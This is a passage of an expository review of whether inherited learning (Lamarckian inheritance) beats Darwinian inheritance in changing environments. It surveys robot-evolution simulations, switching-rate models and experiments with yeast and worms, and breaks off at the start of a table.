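Environmental change does not always favour Darwinian inheritance. Curran and O'Sullivan (2011), in *An analysis of Lamarckian learning in changing environments*, gave what they describe as the first formal proof that Lamarckian inheritance can dominate learning that offspring do not inherit. They built a model with adjustable parameters to show which conditions favour each type of inheritance, and checked its predictions empirically. The proof does not establish how often real environments meet the conditions that favour Lamarckian inheritance.

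In *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023) simulated agents that each carried a string of ten binary digits. An agent's fitness was the fraction of its digits that matched a target string. Agents learned by flipping a random digit and undoing the flip if it lowered their fitness. Every 100 time steps, roughly the time an agent took to reproduce, each digit of the target had an even chance of changing. Over 20 runs, average fitness was 0.67 with inherited learning, 0.60 with uninherited learning and 0.52 without learning.

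The difference between scrambling and reversal explains much of the contrast with Paenke's results. After the target is scrambled, an agent that had matched all ten digits will match five on average, the same as an agent that had learned nothing. Inheritance therefore does no harm when the target changes, and it may help until the next change. If every digit had reversed instead, the first agent would have matched none. These agents also had no trouble unlearning, because their random flips tested alternatives to a digit no matter how long their ancestors had kept it.

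The ranking also depended on the resources agents needed to learn and reproduce. Thomsen and Rasmussen made agents use resources for each attempt at learning, and in some runs required learners to use more to reproduce, on the grounds that they need extra machinery. When all agents needed the same resources to reproduce, Lamarckian agents dominated in changing environments. They lost their lead under the fastest and most thorough changes when they needed 1.2 times the resources of agents whose learning was not inherited, which needed 1.2 times those of agents that could not learn.

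Inherited learning also helps when the environment changes once and permanently. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, modelled a population in which a few individuals already have the behaviour that suits the new conditions and the rest have the old one. With selection alone, adaptation takes longer the rarer the suited individuals are, with no upper limit, and never happens if there are none. If the others learn and pass on what they learn, the expected time to adapt stays below a fixed limit however rare the suited individuals were at first.

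Even here, weak inherited learning can slow the final approach. As the others improve, the individuals already suited to the new environment lose the advantage that would have let them take over. Suppose the best frequency of some action rises from 20 to 80 percent. Under Lo and Zhao's formulas, selection alone eventually closes about 56 percent of the remaining gap per generation. With inherited learning, the long-run rate is the fraction that learning closes per generation. If that fraction is only 10 percent, the population eventually adapts more slowly than it would without inherited learning.

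Their rule for learning also shows how much entrenchment owes to the rule in Paenke's model. Lo and Zhao assume that each generation closes a fixed fraction of the gap to the optimum, however far away it is. Deeply committed heirs therefore learn the most, whereas in Paenke's model they learn very little. Applying the fixed-fraction rule to the two-environment example, with half the gap closed per generation and no selection or mutation, gives a much milder penalty:

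| Generations between switches | Average chance of right phenotype, *q* = 1 | Average chance of right phenotype, *q* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 70% | 75% |
| 3 | 74% | 75% |
| 4 | 78% | 75% |

Inherited learning still does worse under rapid reversal, but it helps when conditions last as few as four generations. How long conditions must last for it to help therefore depends heavily on how easily an individual can unlearn what it inherited. *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024) also found that simulated robots did better with Lamarckian inheritance in changing surroundings, but *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) found exceptions.

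### What the switching models leave out

Paenke and colleagues studied an environment that alternates between two states, so a Darwinian population can stay at a stable middle position from which learning can reach both. If conditions changed just as fast but never returned to earlier states, no such position would exist, and inherited learning might help even under rapid change. If fast cycles accompanied a slow trend, inherited learning would probably still be a disadvantage.

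In the model, learning uses no resources and always makes changes in the right direction. Hogrefe notes that the balance between learning and inheritance could shift if learning did use resources, and that the two might depend on each other in ways the model ignores. If each attempt at learning used up time or food, a Darwinian population would spend them relearning the same things in every generation, which would favour inheritance. The machinery that writes learned changes back into the genotype also uses no resources in the model, and inheritance would be less favoured if it did.

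The birds in the model also cannot tell which environment they are in before they choose. If they could, they might inherit a preference for red in one environment and for blue in the other, and would have nothing to unlearn after a switch. Parents pass on their preferences but not their injuries, so the disadvantage in the model comes entirely from inheriting learning that was correct when the parents acquired it.

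## Why some environmental change does no harm

Lamarckian inheritance did worse than Darwinian inheritance in Paenke's rapidly switching environments, and also when Sasaki and Tokoro changed which materials were food and which were poison. It did better than Darwinian inheritance in robots evolved on changing terrain. These findings are compatible because reversing the rules makes good behaviour bad, while a good way of walking usually remains at least passable on different ground.

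### Robots on changing terrain

Luo's group followed up its experiments on flat ground with *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments*. The robots had the same body size and number of learning trials as before, and they had to reach two target points within 60 simulated seconds. There were six set-ups. In two, the ground was flat or rugged throughout. In the other four, it alternated between flat and rugged every five or ten generations, starting with either terrain. The researchers ran each set-up ten times per type of inheritance, again for 30 generations.

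The Lamarckian populations had higher fitness in all six set-ups. In the hardest one, which started on rugged ground and changed every five generations, they finished about 33 percent ahead. But inheritance had a short-term drawback when flat ground became rugged. The Lamarckian populations' fitness dropped suddenly, and their surviving robots kept a smaller share of their old fitness than Darwinian survivors did. The researchers suggest that these robots may have become too specialized for the easy terrain. The Lamarckian populations recovered in the next generation, while the Darwinian ones kept declining for a generation or two and then struggled to recover. A change from rugged to flat ground caused no noticeable drop in either.

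Only the ground changed in these experiments. The targets stayed in the same places, and the researchers had built steering into the controller, so the robots didn't have to learn it. If the target lay to the right, the right-hand joints slowed down by an amount that depended on the angle. At 45 degrees, they received about 13 percent of their normal signal. The robots learned and passed on mainly a way of moving, which was useful on both terrains.

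### Reversing the direction of travel

de Bruin and colleagues set out to explain why the robot experiments disagreed with the older models. They simulated soft robots in two dimensions, each made of 5 to 25 square blocks on a five-by-five grid. Some blocks were rigid, some were soft, and some could stretch and shrink to move the robot. Every block contained a copy of the same small neural network, with 321 adjustable weights, so a controller from one body could operate any other. Each generation had 100 bodies and replaced the previous one entirely. Evolution ran for 100 generations, with 20 runs per condition.

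Each robot had 50 learning trials, and its fitness was the distance it covered in the best of them. The researchers used two learning methods:

- Bayesian optimisation estimates how well untried controllers would perform and how uncertain each estimate is. It then tries one that looks promising or is still very uncertain.
- Reinforcement learning adjusts a single controller in small steps while the robot moves. A second network, the critic, estimates which actions will lead to more progress.

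Under Darwinian inheritance, offspring received the weights their parent had started life with, with a small random change to each. Under Lamarckian inheritance with Bayesian optimisation, they received the parent's eight best controllers and tried these first, which left 42 trials for new ones. With reinforcement learning, they received the controller the parent had used at the start of its best trial. They did not inherit the critic, because its structure depended on the body.

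In the first experiment, the robots crossed randomly generated rugged terrain. The researchers varied how much of the terrain changed between generations, from none upward. Lamarckian inheritance performed better at every level of change, with both learning methods. Its lead was largest when the terrain stayed the same, so change made the parents' learning less useful but not harmful.

The robots then moved to flat ground, where the goal was to travel right in one generation and left in the next. Movement in the wrong direction counted as negative distance. No input indicated the goal, so each robot had to find out by trial which direction brought a reward. Darwinian inheritance now gave higher average performance with both learning methods.

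Finally, the researchers added one input to the network, a sensor that indicated the correct direction. Everything else stayed the same, including the reversal in every generation, but Lamarckian inheritance was clearly better again. The sensor made no difference to the Darwinian populations.

### How a lineage inherits a conditional rule

A robot with the sensor can inherit a rule such as "move toward the signalled side" instead of a habit of moving right. The rule remains correct after a reversal because only the signal changes.

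The two-environment bird example shows how much this can matter. Suppose birds can smell which kind of berry is safe, and each inherits a separate tendency for each smell. Learning changes only the tendency for the smell that is present. As before, each bird gets two tries, and the environment switches every generation.

| Generation | Fixed habit, *q* = 1 | Conditional rule, *q* = 1 | No inherited learning, *q* = 0 |
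|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 44% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 81% | 94% | 75% |
| 4 | 35% | 94% | 75% |
| 5 | 88% | 99.6% | 75% |
| 6 | 23% | 99.6% | 75% |

The percentages are the chances of developing the right phenotype. For a lineage with the conditional rule, the alternating environment amounts to two stable environments, each met every other generation. With the offspring numbers from the earlier example, this lineage grows about 733-fold in ten generations, while the lineage that inherits no learning grows 269-fold.

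The robots had a harder problem than these birds. They had one set of weights for both directions, and the sensor's reading never changed during a robot's life. A robot that learned from scratch gained nothing from this constant input, which probably explains why the sensor did not help the Darwinian populations. For the same reason, no parent could discover during its life that a controller worked in both directions. This became clear only when its offspring tried the controller with the opposite reading.

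De Bruin and colleagues also measured how well inherited controllers performed before any learning. Controllers without the sensor transferred poorly, especially with reinforcement learning. Those with the sensor also transferred poorly at first but worked well after a few generations, so the conditional rule had to build up gradually.

Another test suggests a possible starting point. The researchers gave each of ten evolved bodies ten random controllers and tested every combination in both directions. Without the sensor, a robot's two scores were exact opposites, since it made the same movements whatever the goal. With the sensor, most controllers that were good in one direction were still bad in the other, but a few worked well in both. Lineages with such controllers would do well in every generation, rather than only every second one.

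Biologists face a similar puzzle. When each generation meets only one condition, selection within a generation cannot directly reward the ability to respond differently to different conditions, yet organisms evolve it. One explanation is that lineages that persist through several environments compete with each other, as in the robot case. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) showed that the ability can evolve even without such competition, and proposed that it is a by-product of inefficient short-term selection. If that also holds for inherited learning, a lineage that adapts completely to each new condition may acquire a conditional rule more slowly than one that adapts only partly.

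### Why reinforcement learning suffered more

Without the sensor, reinforcement learning with Lamarckian inheritance had the worst results of the four combinations. De Bruin and colleagues attribute this to how reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation search. Bayesian optimisation explores widely. A robot using it can try its eight inherited controllers, find that they score badly, and spend the other 42 trials on very different ones. Reinforcement learning is better at refining a controller that already works. It starts from a single inherited set of weights that moves the robot efficiently in the wrong direction, and its small adjustments first have to undo that movement. The same problem occurs in Paenke's model, where a strong inherited tendency leaves little chance of discovering the alternative.

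With the sensor, the same combination performed best of the four. Bayesian optimisation found controllers that used the signal sooner, but reinforcement learning improved more on what it inherited. A learning method that makes small refinements therefore depends most on the quality of what it inherits.

### Classifying changes by conflict and predictability

De Bruin and colleagues summarise their results by asking whether new conditions require opposite behaviour, and whether the robot can anticipate them.

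| | Robot can anticipate conditions | Robot cannot anticipate conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change conflicts with earlier learning | Lamarckian better (direction reverses, with sensor) | Darwinian better (direction reverses, no sensor) |
| No conflict | Lamarckian better (terrain stays the same) | Lamarckian better (terrain changes at random) |

Conflict between the old and new conditions is a matter of degree, and could be measured by scoring many controllers in both. If controllers that do well in one tend to do well in the other, as seems likely on rugged terrain, inherited learning gives offspring a head start. If the scores are unrelated, as with Thomsen and Rasmussen's scrambled targets, inherited learning is useless right after a change but does no harm. It puts offspring behind only if good controllers in the old conditions tend to be bad in the new ones. The reversal without a sensor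 is the most extreme case, because the scores have a perfect negative correlation.

Predictability depends on the robot's inputs as well as on the environment. The goal direction reversed every generation, so anyone who knew the parent's direction could have predicted the child's, but the robots had no means of using this regularity. A lineage that passed on the grandparents' learning instead of the parents' would have had the right direction every time. The controller that took a parent furthest the wrong way would also have taken an identical child furthest the right way.

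Some animals can use such a regularity. *Adaptation to Temporally Fluctuating Environments by the Evolution of Maternal Effects* (Dey, Proulx and Teotónio, 2016) describes an experiment in which populations of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* evolved while their eggs hatched either with or without oxygen. Embryos survive a lack of oxygen better if the parent supplies them with more glycogen, a store of energy. When the two conditions strictly alternated between generations, a parent's environment was a reliable signal that its young would meet the opposite one. The worms evolved to adjust the glycogen they gave their embryos to the conditions they had experienced.

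### Limits of the classification

All three experiments used one simulator and one task, moving along a line. *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots* (de Bruin, Glette and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulator for a different task, in which robots had to catch a falling box and carry it to the right. The box started from a random position, and the robots could sense their distance from it. Robots that inherited their parent's best controllers did significantly better than Darwinian ones. This result fits the classification, but it is weaker evidence about changes that occur only between generations, because the box's position changed from trial to trial and a parent could already learn a general response during its own life.

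The direction also reversed in every generation, and the researchers did not try longer intervals. Paenke's results suggest that Lamarckian inheritance would do better without a sensor if reversals were rare enough. So conflict and unpredictability may both be necessary for Lamarckian inheritance to do worse, but they are not sufficient. Longer intervals could also weaken a conditional rule. With a reversal in every generation, each lineage practised both responses regularly. If the goal stayed on the right for 50 generations, learning could overwrite the weights that produced the response to a signal on the left, and the lineage might have only a fixed habit left when the direction reversed.

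The classification also leaves out changes in the body. Muff, Miras and Eiben (2026), in *Limits of Lamarckian Evolution Under Pressure of Morphological Novelty*, evolved walking robots on flat ground that never changed. Lamarckian populations walked further than Darwinian ones when selection rewarded only distance. When it also rewarded unusual bodies, the difference was no longer statistically significant. With that added reward, offspring resembled their parents less, and inherited controllers worked best in bodies similar to those in which they were learned. An inherited skill can therefore work less well in a different body even when the environment stays the same.

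The size of the Lamarckian advantage also depends on the comparison group. In de Bruin's direction experiments, the Darwinian robots' inherited controllers scored about zero before learning, so those populations had not evolved a useful starting point. The experiments therefore came close to comparing a trained controller with an untrained one. A Darwinian population with good starting weights, like those Rocha and colleagues believed their networks had evolved, might have narrowed the gap on rugged terrain and widened its lead in the reversal test.

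*Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Its simulated creatures lived on a grid, learned when to rest, harvest or divide, and passed part of what they had learned to their young. Each population could make up to 512 inherited updates, all of the same size, and succeeded if it then filled at least 95 percent of the grid for a sustained period. All 20 populations that inherited learned preferences succeeded. When random changes of the same overall size replaced the learned ones, at most 2 of 20 did, but many of those changes affected situations the creatures could never meet. When the researchers randomised preferences only within the situations where learning had occurred, 18 of 20 succeeded. Against this stronger comparison, the benefit of inheriting what parents had learned was mainly speed.

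In the same simulation, inheritance mattered less when relearning was easy. After the 512 updates, the researchers erased the inherited preferences of newborns in some runs, and only 6 of 20 populations succeeded. When the newborns also learned four times as fast, all 20 succeeded.

De Bruin's sensor was always right, and the meaning of its signal never changed. If the signal had begun to point away from the goal, the conditional rule would have sent every heir the wrong way, just as a fixed habit does after a reversal. The lineage would also have had more to unlearn, because both of its responses would have been wrong.

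## How long an inherited state should last

A lineage can keep a parental state for some generations and then lose it, rather than inheriting it indefinitely or starting afresh in every generation. The best duration depends mainly on how long the environment stays the same.

### When responding afresh is too slow

According to Lachmann and Jablonka (1996), in *The Inheritance of Phenotypes*, inheriting a parent's response is an advantage under two conditions. The environment that favours the response must last longer than a generation, and individuals that start without the response must be slow to develop it and suffer in the meantime. They may be slow because the trigger is rare or because the change takes time. For example, *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy* models yeast that move between glucose and maltose. In the model, cells adjust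 quickly in glucose, their preferred sugar, but are stuck in whatever state they are in when they meet maltose. Organisms that could respond immediately and without losing fitness would gain nothing from inheriting their parents' state.

To see how the two conditions interact, suppose a chick that hatches without a preference has 10 percent fewer offspring than it could, because it gets sick while learning which berries are safe. A chick that inherits the right preference has the maximum number of offspring, and one that inherits the wrong preference has half as many. If every generation learns afresh, the lineage always grows at 0.9 times its maximum rate. If chicks inherit a preference and can correct a wrong one within one generation, the lineage grows at 0.5 times its maximum rate in the first generation after the safe berries change, and at the maximum rate in all the others.

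Inheritance gives an average factor of 0.87 with a switch every five generations, which is worse than learning afresh, and 0.93 with a switch every ten, which is better. The two are equal when switches are about 6.6 generations apart. If the lineage needed three bad generations to lose the wrong preference, they would be equal at about 20.

### Random switching and the 1/*n* rule

In Lachmann and Jablonka's basic model, which leaves out learning, an asexual organism is in one of two states: A₁, which suits environment E₁, or A₂, which suits E₂. The environment switches between the two every *n* generations. Individuals have fitness *g* in the right state and *b* in the wrong one. Each offspring has a chance *m* of being in the opposite state to its parent. The environment has no effect on *m*, so inheritance is still Darwinian, whether the state is a DNA sequence, a chemical mark on the DNA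 or a habit that the young copy.

If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the numbers of individuals in each state, one generation in E₁ changes them to

*a*₁′ = (1 − *m*) *g* *a*₁ + *m* *b* *a*₂

*a*₂′ = *m* *g* *a*₁ + (1 − *m*) *b* *a*₂.

The four coefficients form a matrix, *M*₁. Swapping *g* and *b* gives the matrix for E₂, *M*₂. A full cycle is *n* generations in each environment, so its effect is the product

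*T* = *M*₂ⁿ *M*₁ⁿ.

After many cycles, the mix of the two states follows the same pattern every cycle. The population then multiplies by a constant factor per cycle, which is the largest eigenvalue of *T*. The 2*n*-th root of that eigenvalue is the growth factor per generation, and the logarithm of this growth factor is the long-term growth rate Λ.

For *n* = 27, *g* = 1.1 and *b* = 0.9, Lachmann and Jablonka report a growth factor of 1.03 when *m* = 0.05 and 0.99 when *m* = 0.001, a difference of 4 percent per generation. Recalculating from the matrices gives 1.028 and 0.997, so the difference is closer to 3 percent. Even so, over 100 generations the population with *m* = 0.05 grows about 16-fold, while the one with *m* = 0.001 shrinks by more than a quarter.

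| Switching rate *m* | Average duration of a state (generations) | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 0.037 (1/27) | 27 | 1.027 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.028 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.012 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.000 |

When the environment changes every *n* generations, the best switching rate is approximately 1/*n*. The most successful lines of descent switch state only when the environment changes, so in each interval they switch in one generation and keep their state in the other *n* − 1. If *m* is the switching rate per generation, the probability of this sequence is *m*(1 − *m*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is highest when *m* = 1/*n*. For *n* = 27, the probability is 1.4 percent at *m* = 1/27. It is only 0.1 percent at *m* = 0.001, where lines rarely switch when they need to, and 0.06 percent at *m* = 0.2, where they rarely keep a state long enough. A state lasts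 1/*m* generations on average, so at the best rate it lasts about as long as the conditions it suits.

The approximation is good when the intervals are long or the wrong state is very harmful. In the example neither condition quite holds, and lines that switch at the wrong time, or switch back and forth, still leave a fair number of descendants, so the best rate is nearer 1/20 than 1/27. With the same fitness values and *n* = 100, the best rate is about 0.011, close to the predicted 0.01. If one environment lasts longer than the other, each state should have its own rate, matched to the duration of the environment it suits.

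Selection for a suitable switching rate can be strong. As the intervals lengthen, a population with the best rate spends nearly all its time well adapted, and its growth factor approaches *g*. Without switching, a population in either state is well adapted half the time and grows by a factor of √(*gb*) per generation on average. With the fitness values above, the advantage of switching approaches 11 percent per generation.

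Lachmann and Jablonka put ordinary mutation rates at 1 in 10,000 or lower, so they predict that organisms facing shorter cycles will have a faster way of changing state. This mechanism must affect only the relevant genes, because a high mutation rate everywhere would be harmful. They point to *Escherichia coli* bacteria that infect the urinary tract and switch their surface hairs on and off through chemical marks near one gene. The yeast *Candida albicans* switches between a white and an opaque form, more often in one direction than in the other. Both live in hosts whose defences keep changing.

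Persisters are bacteria that grow little but survive conditions that would otherwise wipe out the population. According to *Integrative biology of persister cell formation*, the best fraction of persisters in a simple model equals the probability of such conditions. That fraction doesn't determine how long a cell should remain a persister, because different switching rates can produce the same fraction. If differences in growth are ignored, persisters make up 1 percent of the population when cells enter the state at a rate of 0.001 per generation and leave at 0.099, and also when they enter at 0.0001 and leave at 0.0099. Cells remain persisters for about 10 generations on average in the first case and about 100 in the second.

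### Switching in response to the environment

In the second version of the model, the environment causes the switch. Individuals in the wrong state change to the right one with probability ν, the induction rate, and individuals in the right state never change. Offspring inherit the new state, so the inheritance is Lamarckian.

In this version, a higher ν is always better, because the environment never triggers a switch in the wrong direction. For *n* = 20 and the same fitness values, Lachmann and Jablonka found that an induction rate of only 0.055 gives the same growth as the best possible random rate, a factor of about 1.021 per generation. By their formulas, an induction rate of 0.5 raises this factor to 1.080, and a rate of 1 raises it to 1.089. The maximum stays below 1.1 because the switch comes after selection, so the first generation in a new environment always has lower fitness.

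Even a weak response to the environment thus helps as much as perfectly tuned random switching. Random switching must constantly produce poorly adapted individuals so that some are ready for the next change, whereas induced switching produces none while conditions stay the same. This comparison assumes that organisms detect their environment without error. Unreliable signals would reduce the advantage of induced switching.

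### Carry-over in random environments

Jablonka, Oborny and colleagues (1995), in *The adaptive advantage of phenotypic memory in changing environments*, had earlier compared three strategies in three kinds of environment. The first was a genetically fixed phenotype, the second was full plasticity, in which the environment could always induce a new phenotype, and the third was carry-over, in which an induced phenotype lasted for several generations after the conditions that induced it had ended. Calculations and simulations showed that carry-over can be better in random environments, even against highly plastic competitors.

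Carry-over does better than plasticity when conditions usually persist and responding afresh in every generation would reduce fitness more than occasional mistakes do. In the berry example, the long-term growth rate depends only on the proportion of generations that follow a switch, so the regularity of the switches does not matter. Inheriting the preference is better if the chance of a switch is below about 15 percent per generation, which corresponds to an autocorrelation above about 0.7. If learning reduced the number of offspring by 2 percent instead of 10, the chance would have to be below 3 percent.

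A state can also persist because organisms delay switching. *Hysteresis Can Grant Fitness in Stochastically Varying Environment* models organisms that switch between two states when a fluctuating environment crosses a threshold. Growth was highest at an intermediate threshold. Organisms with a very high threshold hardly ever switched, and those with a very low one switched constantly.

Organisms may also combine inheritance with plasticity, using their parents' information only until they can get their own. Kronholm (2022), in *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes*, simulated this in populations of up to 5,000 individuals whose lives had five stages. In the first stage, an individual could not sense its surroundings, but it could adjust its phenotype using a signal its parents had received at the end of their lives. It then lost the inherited information and could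 respond to its own signals. The environment fluctuated in a regular wave. The populations could also evolve to vary at random, or follow the changes through genetic adaptation.

Populations consistently evolved to use parental information when a full wave of environmental change took between about 3 and 32 generations and the signals were at least moderately reliable. When a wave took one generation, conditions changed too much between parent and offspring for this information to help. When it took 100 or more, genetic adaptation could keep up. In one favourable case, with a wave of about 32 generations, parental information raised average fitness from 0.72 to 0.76.

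That gain was enough for selection to favour using parental information, but plasticity within a lifetime always brought a larger one. Using parental information carried a small fitness penalty in these runs, and it no longer evolved when Kronholm doubled the penalties for all the adjustments. He suggests this may explain why a review of many experiments found mostly weak effects of this kind. But the benefit was limited partly because the model let parents' information matter only in the first fifth of life. Inheritance should help more if the young were slower to gain information of their own.

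### Variation that offspring do not inherit

Changing environments can favour random switching, but they do not necessarily favour ever more random variation. Carja and Feldman (2011), in *An equilibrium for phenotypic variance in fluctuating environments owing to epigenetics*, examined genes that make individuals more variable without changing the average phenotype. An earlier simulation by Feinberg and Irizarry had suggested that changing environments favour such genes. Carja and Feldman repeated it with 10,000 individuals and an environment that changed every five generations, but ran it for 40,000 generations. When variation started low, it increased for about 1,000 generations. The increase had reversed by generation 5,000, and by about generation 10,000 variation had settled at a level that did not depend on where it started.

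They then followed two versions of a single gene, one of which doubled the spread of phenotypes. When the environment changed rapidly, the version with more spread settled at a frequency of about 50 percent. When changes came more than 50 generations apart, it settled at about 20 percent, about the same as in a constant environment. But when they removed mutation between the two versions, the version with more spread always disappeared within 10,000 generations.

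The last result makes it doubtful that selection favoured extra variation in these conditions, because mutation alone would produce a frequency of 50 percent if it were equally common in both directions. Carja and Feldman instead interpret the equilibrium as evidence that weak selection for more variance can occur when mutation keeps reintroducing it.

Inheritance explains the contrast with the 1/*n* rule. In Lachmann and Jablonka's model, an individual that survives a change by being in the right state passes that state on, whereas in Carja and Feldman's, random deviations aren't inherited, so a survivor's offspring are no better prepared than anyone else's. The closest case in the table above is *m* = 0.5, where an offspring's state is unrelated to its parent's and almost all the benefit of switching is lost.

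### Engineered switching in yeast

Stajic, Bank and Gordo (2022), in *Adaptive Potential of Epigenetic Switching During Adaptation to Fluctuating Environments*, tested the theory with yeast strains in which the gene *URA3* sits near the end of a chromosome, where the cell's silencing machinery can turn it off. Daughter cells usually inherit the gene's on or off state. Cells need the gene on to grow without uracil, a building block of RNA, and off when exposed to the drug 5-FOA, which the gene's product turns into a poison.

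In the fast-switching strain, the gene turned on and off at a rate of about one in 100. In the slow-switching strain, it turned on at the same rate but turned off at a rate of only about one in a million. Each strain competed with a version of itself that lacked part of the silencing machinery. These non-switchers could adapt only by mutation, at a rate of about one in 100,000. The researchers mixed one switcher with every 100 non-switchers, about a million cells in all, and alternated the two media every one, two or four days. They ran 24 populations per regime for 16 days, which they count as roughly 200 generations.

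The fast switchers started in low numbers, but after four days they were the majority in all 72 populations in changing environments. By the end they made up more than 90 percent of the cells in 23 of 24 populations where the environment changed daily, 23 of 24 where it changed every two days, and 20 of 24 where it changed every four days.

The slow switchers did much worse. With changes every four days, all 24 of their populations died out, compared with none of those containing fast switchers. Two of 24 died out with changes every two days, and none with daily changes. In most of the surviving populations, non-switchers made up more than 90 percent of the cells. The non-switchers had the same damage to their silencing machinery in both competitions, so poor health from that damage can't be the only reason they lost the first one.

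The theory did less well on other points. Four days are about 50 generations by the researchers' count, so the 1/*n* rule gives a best rate of about 0.02 for four-day intervals, close to that of the fast switchers, and about 0.08 for one-day intervals. The fast switchers should therefore have been better matched to the four-day regime, but they dominated slightly fewer populations in it than in the one-day regime. The way cells resisted the drug did differ between regimes. When Stajic and colleagues added a chemical that blocks the silencing machinery, cells from the four-day regime lost their resistance. Some cells from the one-day regime kept theirs even though they could also still grow without uracil, so they had apparently evolved a different, genetic solution.

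The switchers also survived longer than expected in constant environments, where mutation should be better because it is permanent. With the drug always present, the fast switchers rose to 98 percent of the cells within three days. Non-switchers with useful mutations then spread, but the switchers still averaged 59 percent at the end.

The experiment is good evidence that a state can last too long. It did not test whether a state can end too soon, because no strain switched faster than the best rate for all the intervals. It also did not test the advantage of induced switching, because all the switching was random.

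### Offspring unlike their parents

When conditions alternate every generation, *n* is 1 and the best switching rate is 1, so every offspring should be in the opposite state to its parent. More generally, Lind and Spagopoulou (2018), in *Evolutionary consequences of epigenetic inheritance*, predict that offspring should inherit the parental state if the environment changes slowly, but not if parents and offspring usually meet opposite conditions. In the second case, parents can still prepare their offspring for what is coming, which biologists call an anticipatory parental effect. Lind and Spagopoulou noted that direct tests were lacking for slowly changing environments, but cited the worm experiment by Dey and colleagues as support for the prediction about opposite conditions.

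That experiment followed 16 populations of 10,000 worms for 60 generations. In half of the generations, the eggs had to hatch with almost no oxygen. In four populations, the conditions nearly always alternated, so offspring experienced the same conditions as their mothers only 5 percent of the time. In eight others, the order was irregular and offspring experienced the same conditions as their mothers 46 percent of the time. The last four had 30 generations with almost no oxygen followed by 30 with normal oxygen. At the start, lack of oxygen halved the proportion of embryos that hatched, whatever conditions their mothers had experienced.

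By the end, embryos in the alternating populations hatched better without oxygen than the original worms' embryos did, but only if their mothers had hatched with oxygen and so supplied more glycogen. The adaptation lowered the populations' fitness when two generations in a row lacked oxygen, a sequence they had rarely experienced. Their average growth improved across the transitions they had experienced, as theory predicts.

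The irregular populations did not evolve as predicted. In theory, when mothers cannot predict the conditions their offspring will face, selection favours bet-hedging, which here means producing a mixed brood with some embryos suited to each condition. Dey and colleagues simulated the irregular regime with fitness values similar to those they had measured, and a gene for mixed broods reached a frequency of 91 percent within 60 generations. In the real worms, glycogen did not become more variable within broods and may have become less variable. Average growth across the transitions did not improve either.

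The original population may have lacked the necessary genetic variation, and eight populations are few for detecting a small effect. Dey and colleagues also suggest that the worms adapted through effects lasting more than two generations, which they did not measure. They note in support that the irregular populations grew about as well as the alternating ones during the experiment, although tests over two generations showed no improvement.

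The populations kept in one condition for many generations at a time did not evolve a parental effect either, although inheriting the parents' state could in principle have helped them. After 30 generations without oxygen, they laid more eggs whatever the conditions. This is only weak evidence against the prediction for slowly changing environments, because conditions changed just once after the experiment began, and ordinary genetic adaptation was enough.

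Two other experiments that Dey and colleagues discuss had mixed results. In one, researchers exposed larvae of a related worm, *Caenorhabditis remanei*, to heat in every other generation for about 20 generations. At the start, larvae survived heat better if their parents had not experienced it. Alternating heat should favour this effect, but the populations lost it. In the other, the fungus *Neurospora crassa* went through 10 to 14 rounds of selection on when its spores germinated. Unpredictable conditions led to more dormant spores, a form of bet-hedging, but only 12 of the 88 populations evolved in the expected way.

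How long a real inherited state lasts may also depend on more than a fixed chance of ending. In *Transgenerational adaptation to hypoxia*, *C. elegans* worms given extra glucose stored more fat, while their offspring stored less than normal. Offspring that were also given extra glucose did not store more fat in response, as their parents had. Whether offspring repeat a parent's response can therefore depend on whether they meet the same conditions, which a model with a constant switching rate leaves out.

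## How much weight to give inherited and new information

In Lachmann and Jablonka's models, an organism is in one of two states, so its offspring either keep that state or switch. But many traits, such as body size or the strength of a preference, vary continuously. Offspring can then settle on a value between the one they inherited and the one recent experience suggests. Rivoire and Leibler worked out where that value should lie when the optimum keeps changing.

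### Three optional routes

The optimum follows the same rule as before, *x*ₜ = *a x*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ. Each individual inherits a genotype γ, which here is a single number, develops a phenotype φ, and passes a genotype γ′ to all its offspring:

γ′ = *h*γ + κ*z*ₜ + ωφ + mutation

φ = θγ + ρ*y*ₜ + developmental noise

Mutation and developmental noise are random and average zero. The cues *y*ₜ and *z*ₜ are noisy readings of the current optimum. An individual's average number of offspring falls off in a bell curve of width *S* around that optimum:

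exp[*r* − (φ − *x*ₜ)²/(2*S*²)],

where *r* sets the maximum, which only individuals exactly at the optimum reach.

The coefficient *h* is the weight on the inherited state. Rivoire and Leibler write it as λ, but Paenke uses λ for a different quantity, the transmission share *q*. Paenke's rule for partly Lamarckian offspring is the special case in which *h* = 1 − *q*, ω = *q* and κ = 0.

Setting a coefficient to zero closes one of three routes:

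- ρ lets the environment affect the phenotype (plasticity), as when a bird adjusts its preference to what it smells.
- ω lets the phenotype affect the transmitted genotype. A Weismann barrier would block this route.
- κ lets the environment affect the transmitted genotype directly. Bacteria with the immune system CRISPR do this when they insert pieces of a virus's DNA into their own genome, which protects descendants that inherit them.

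With all three closed, inheritance is Darwinian. Because the equations are linear and the random terms follow bell curves, the genotypes in a population settle into a bell curve that is completely described by its mean and variance. Rivoire and Leibler could therefore derive an exact formula for the long-term growth rate Λ, whereas the Price equation covers only one generation at a time.

### The costs of variation and lag

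In the simplest version, all three routes are closed, there is no developmental noise, and offspring inherit the whole genotype plus mutation. If *m* is the population's mean and σ² its variance, then

Λ = *r* − ½ ln(1 + σ²/*S*²) − ½ E[(*m* − *x*)²]/(*S*² + σ²).

The middle term is the fitness lost to variation. Even when the mean is at the optimum, individuals on either side of it leave fewer offspring. The last term is the fitness lost to lag, which grows with the squared distance between the mean and the optimum. More mutation reduces the lag, because selection moves a more varied population faster, but it increases the loss from variation.

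For *a* = 0.9, disturbances *b*ₜ with variance 1 and *S* = 1, the formula gives these losses in growth rate:

| Mutation variance per generation | Cost of variation | Cost of lag | Total |
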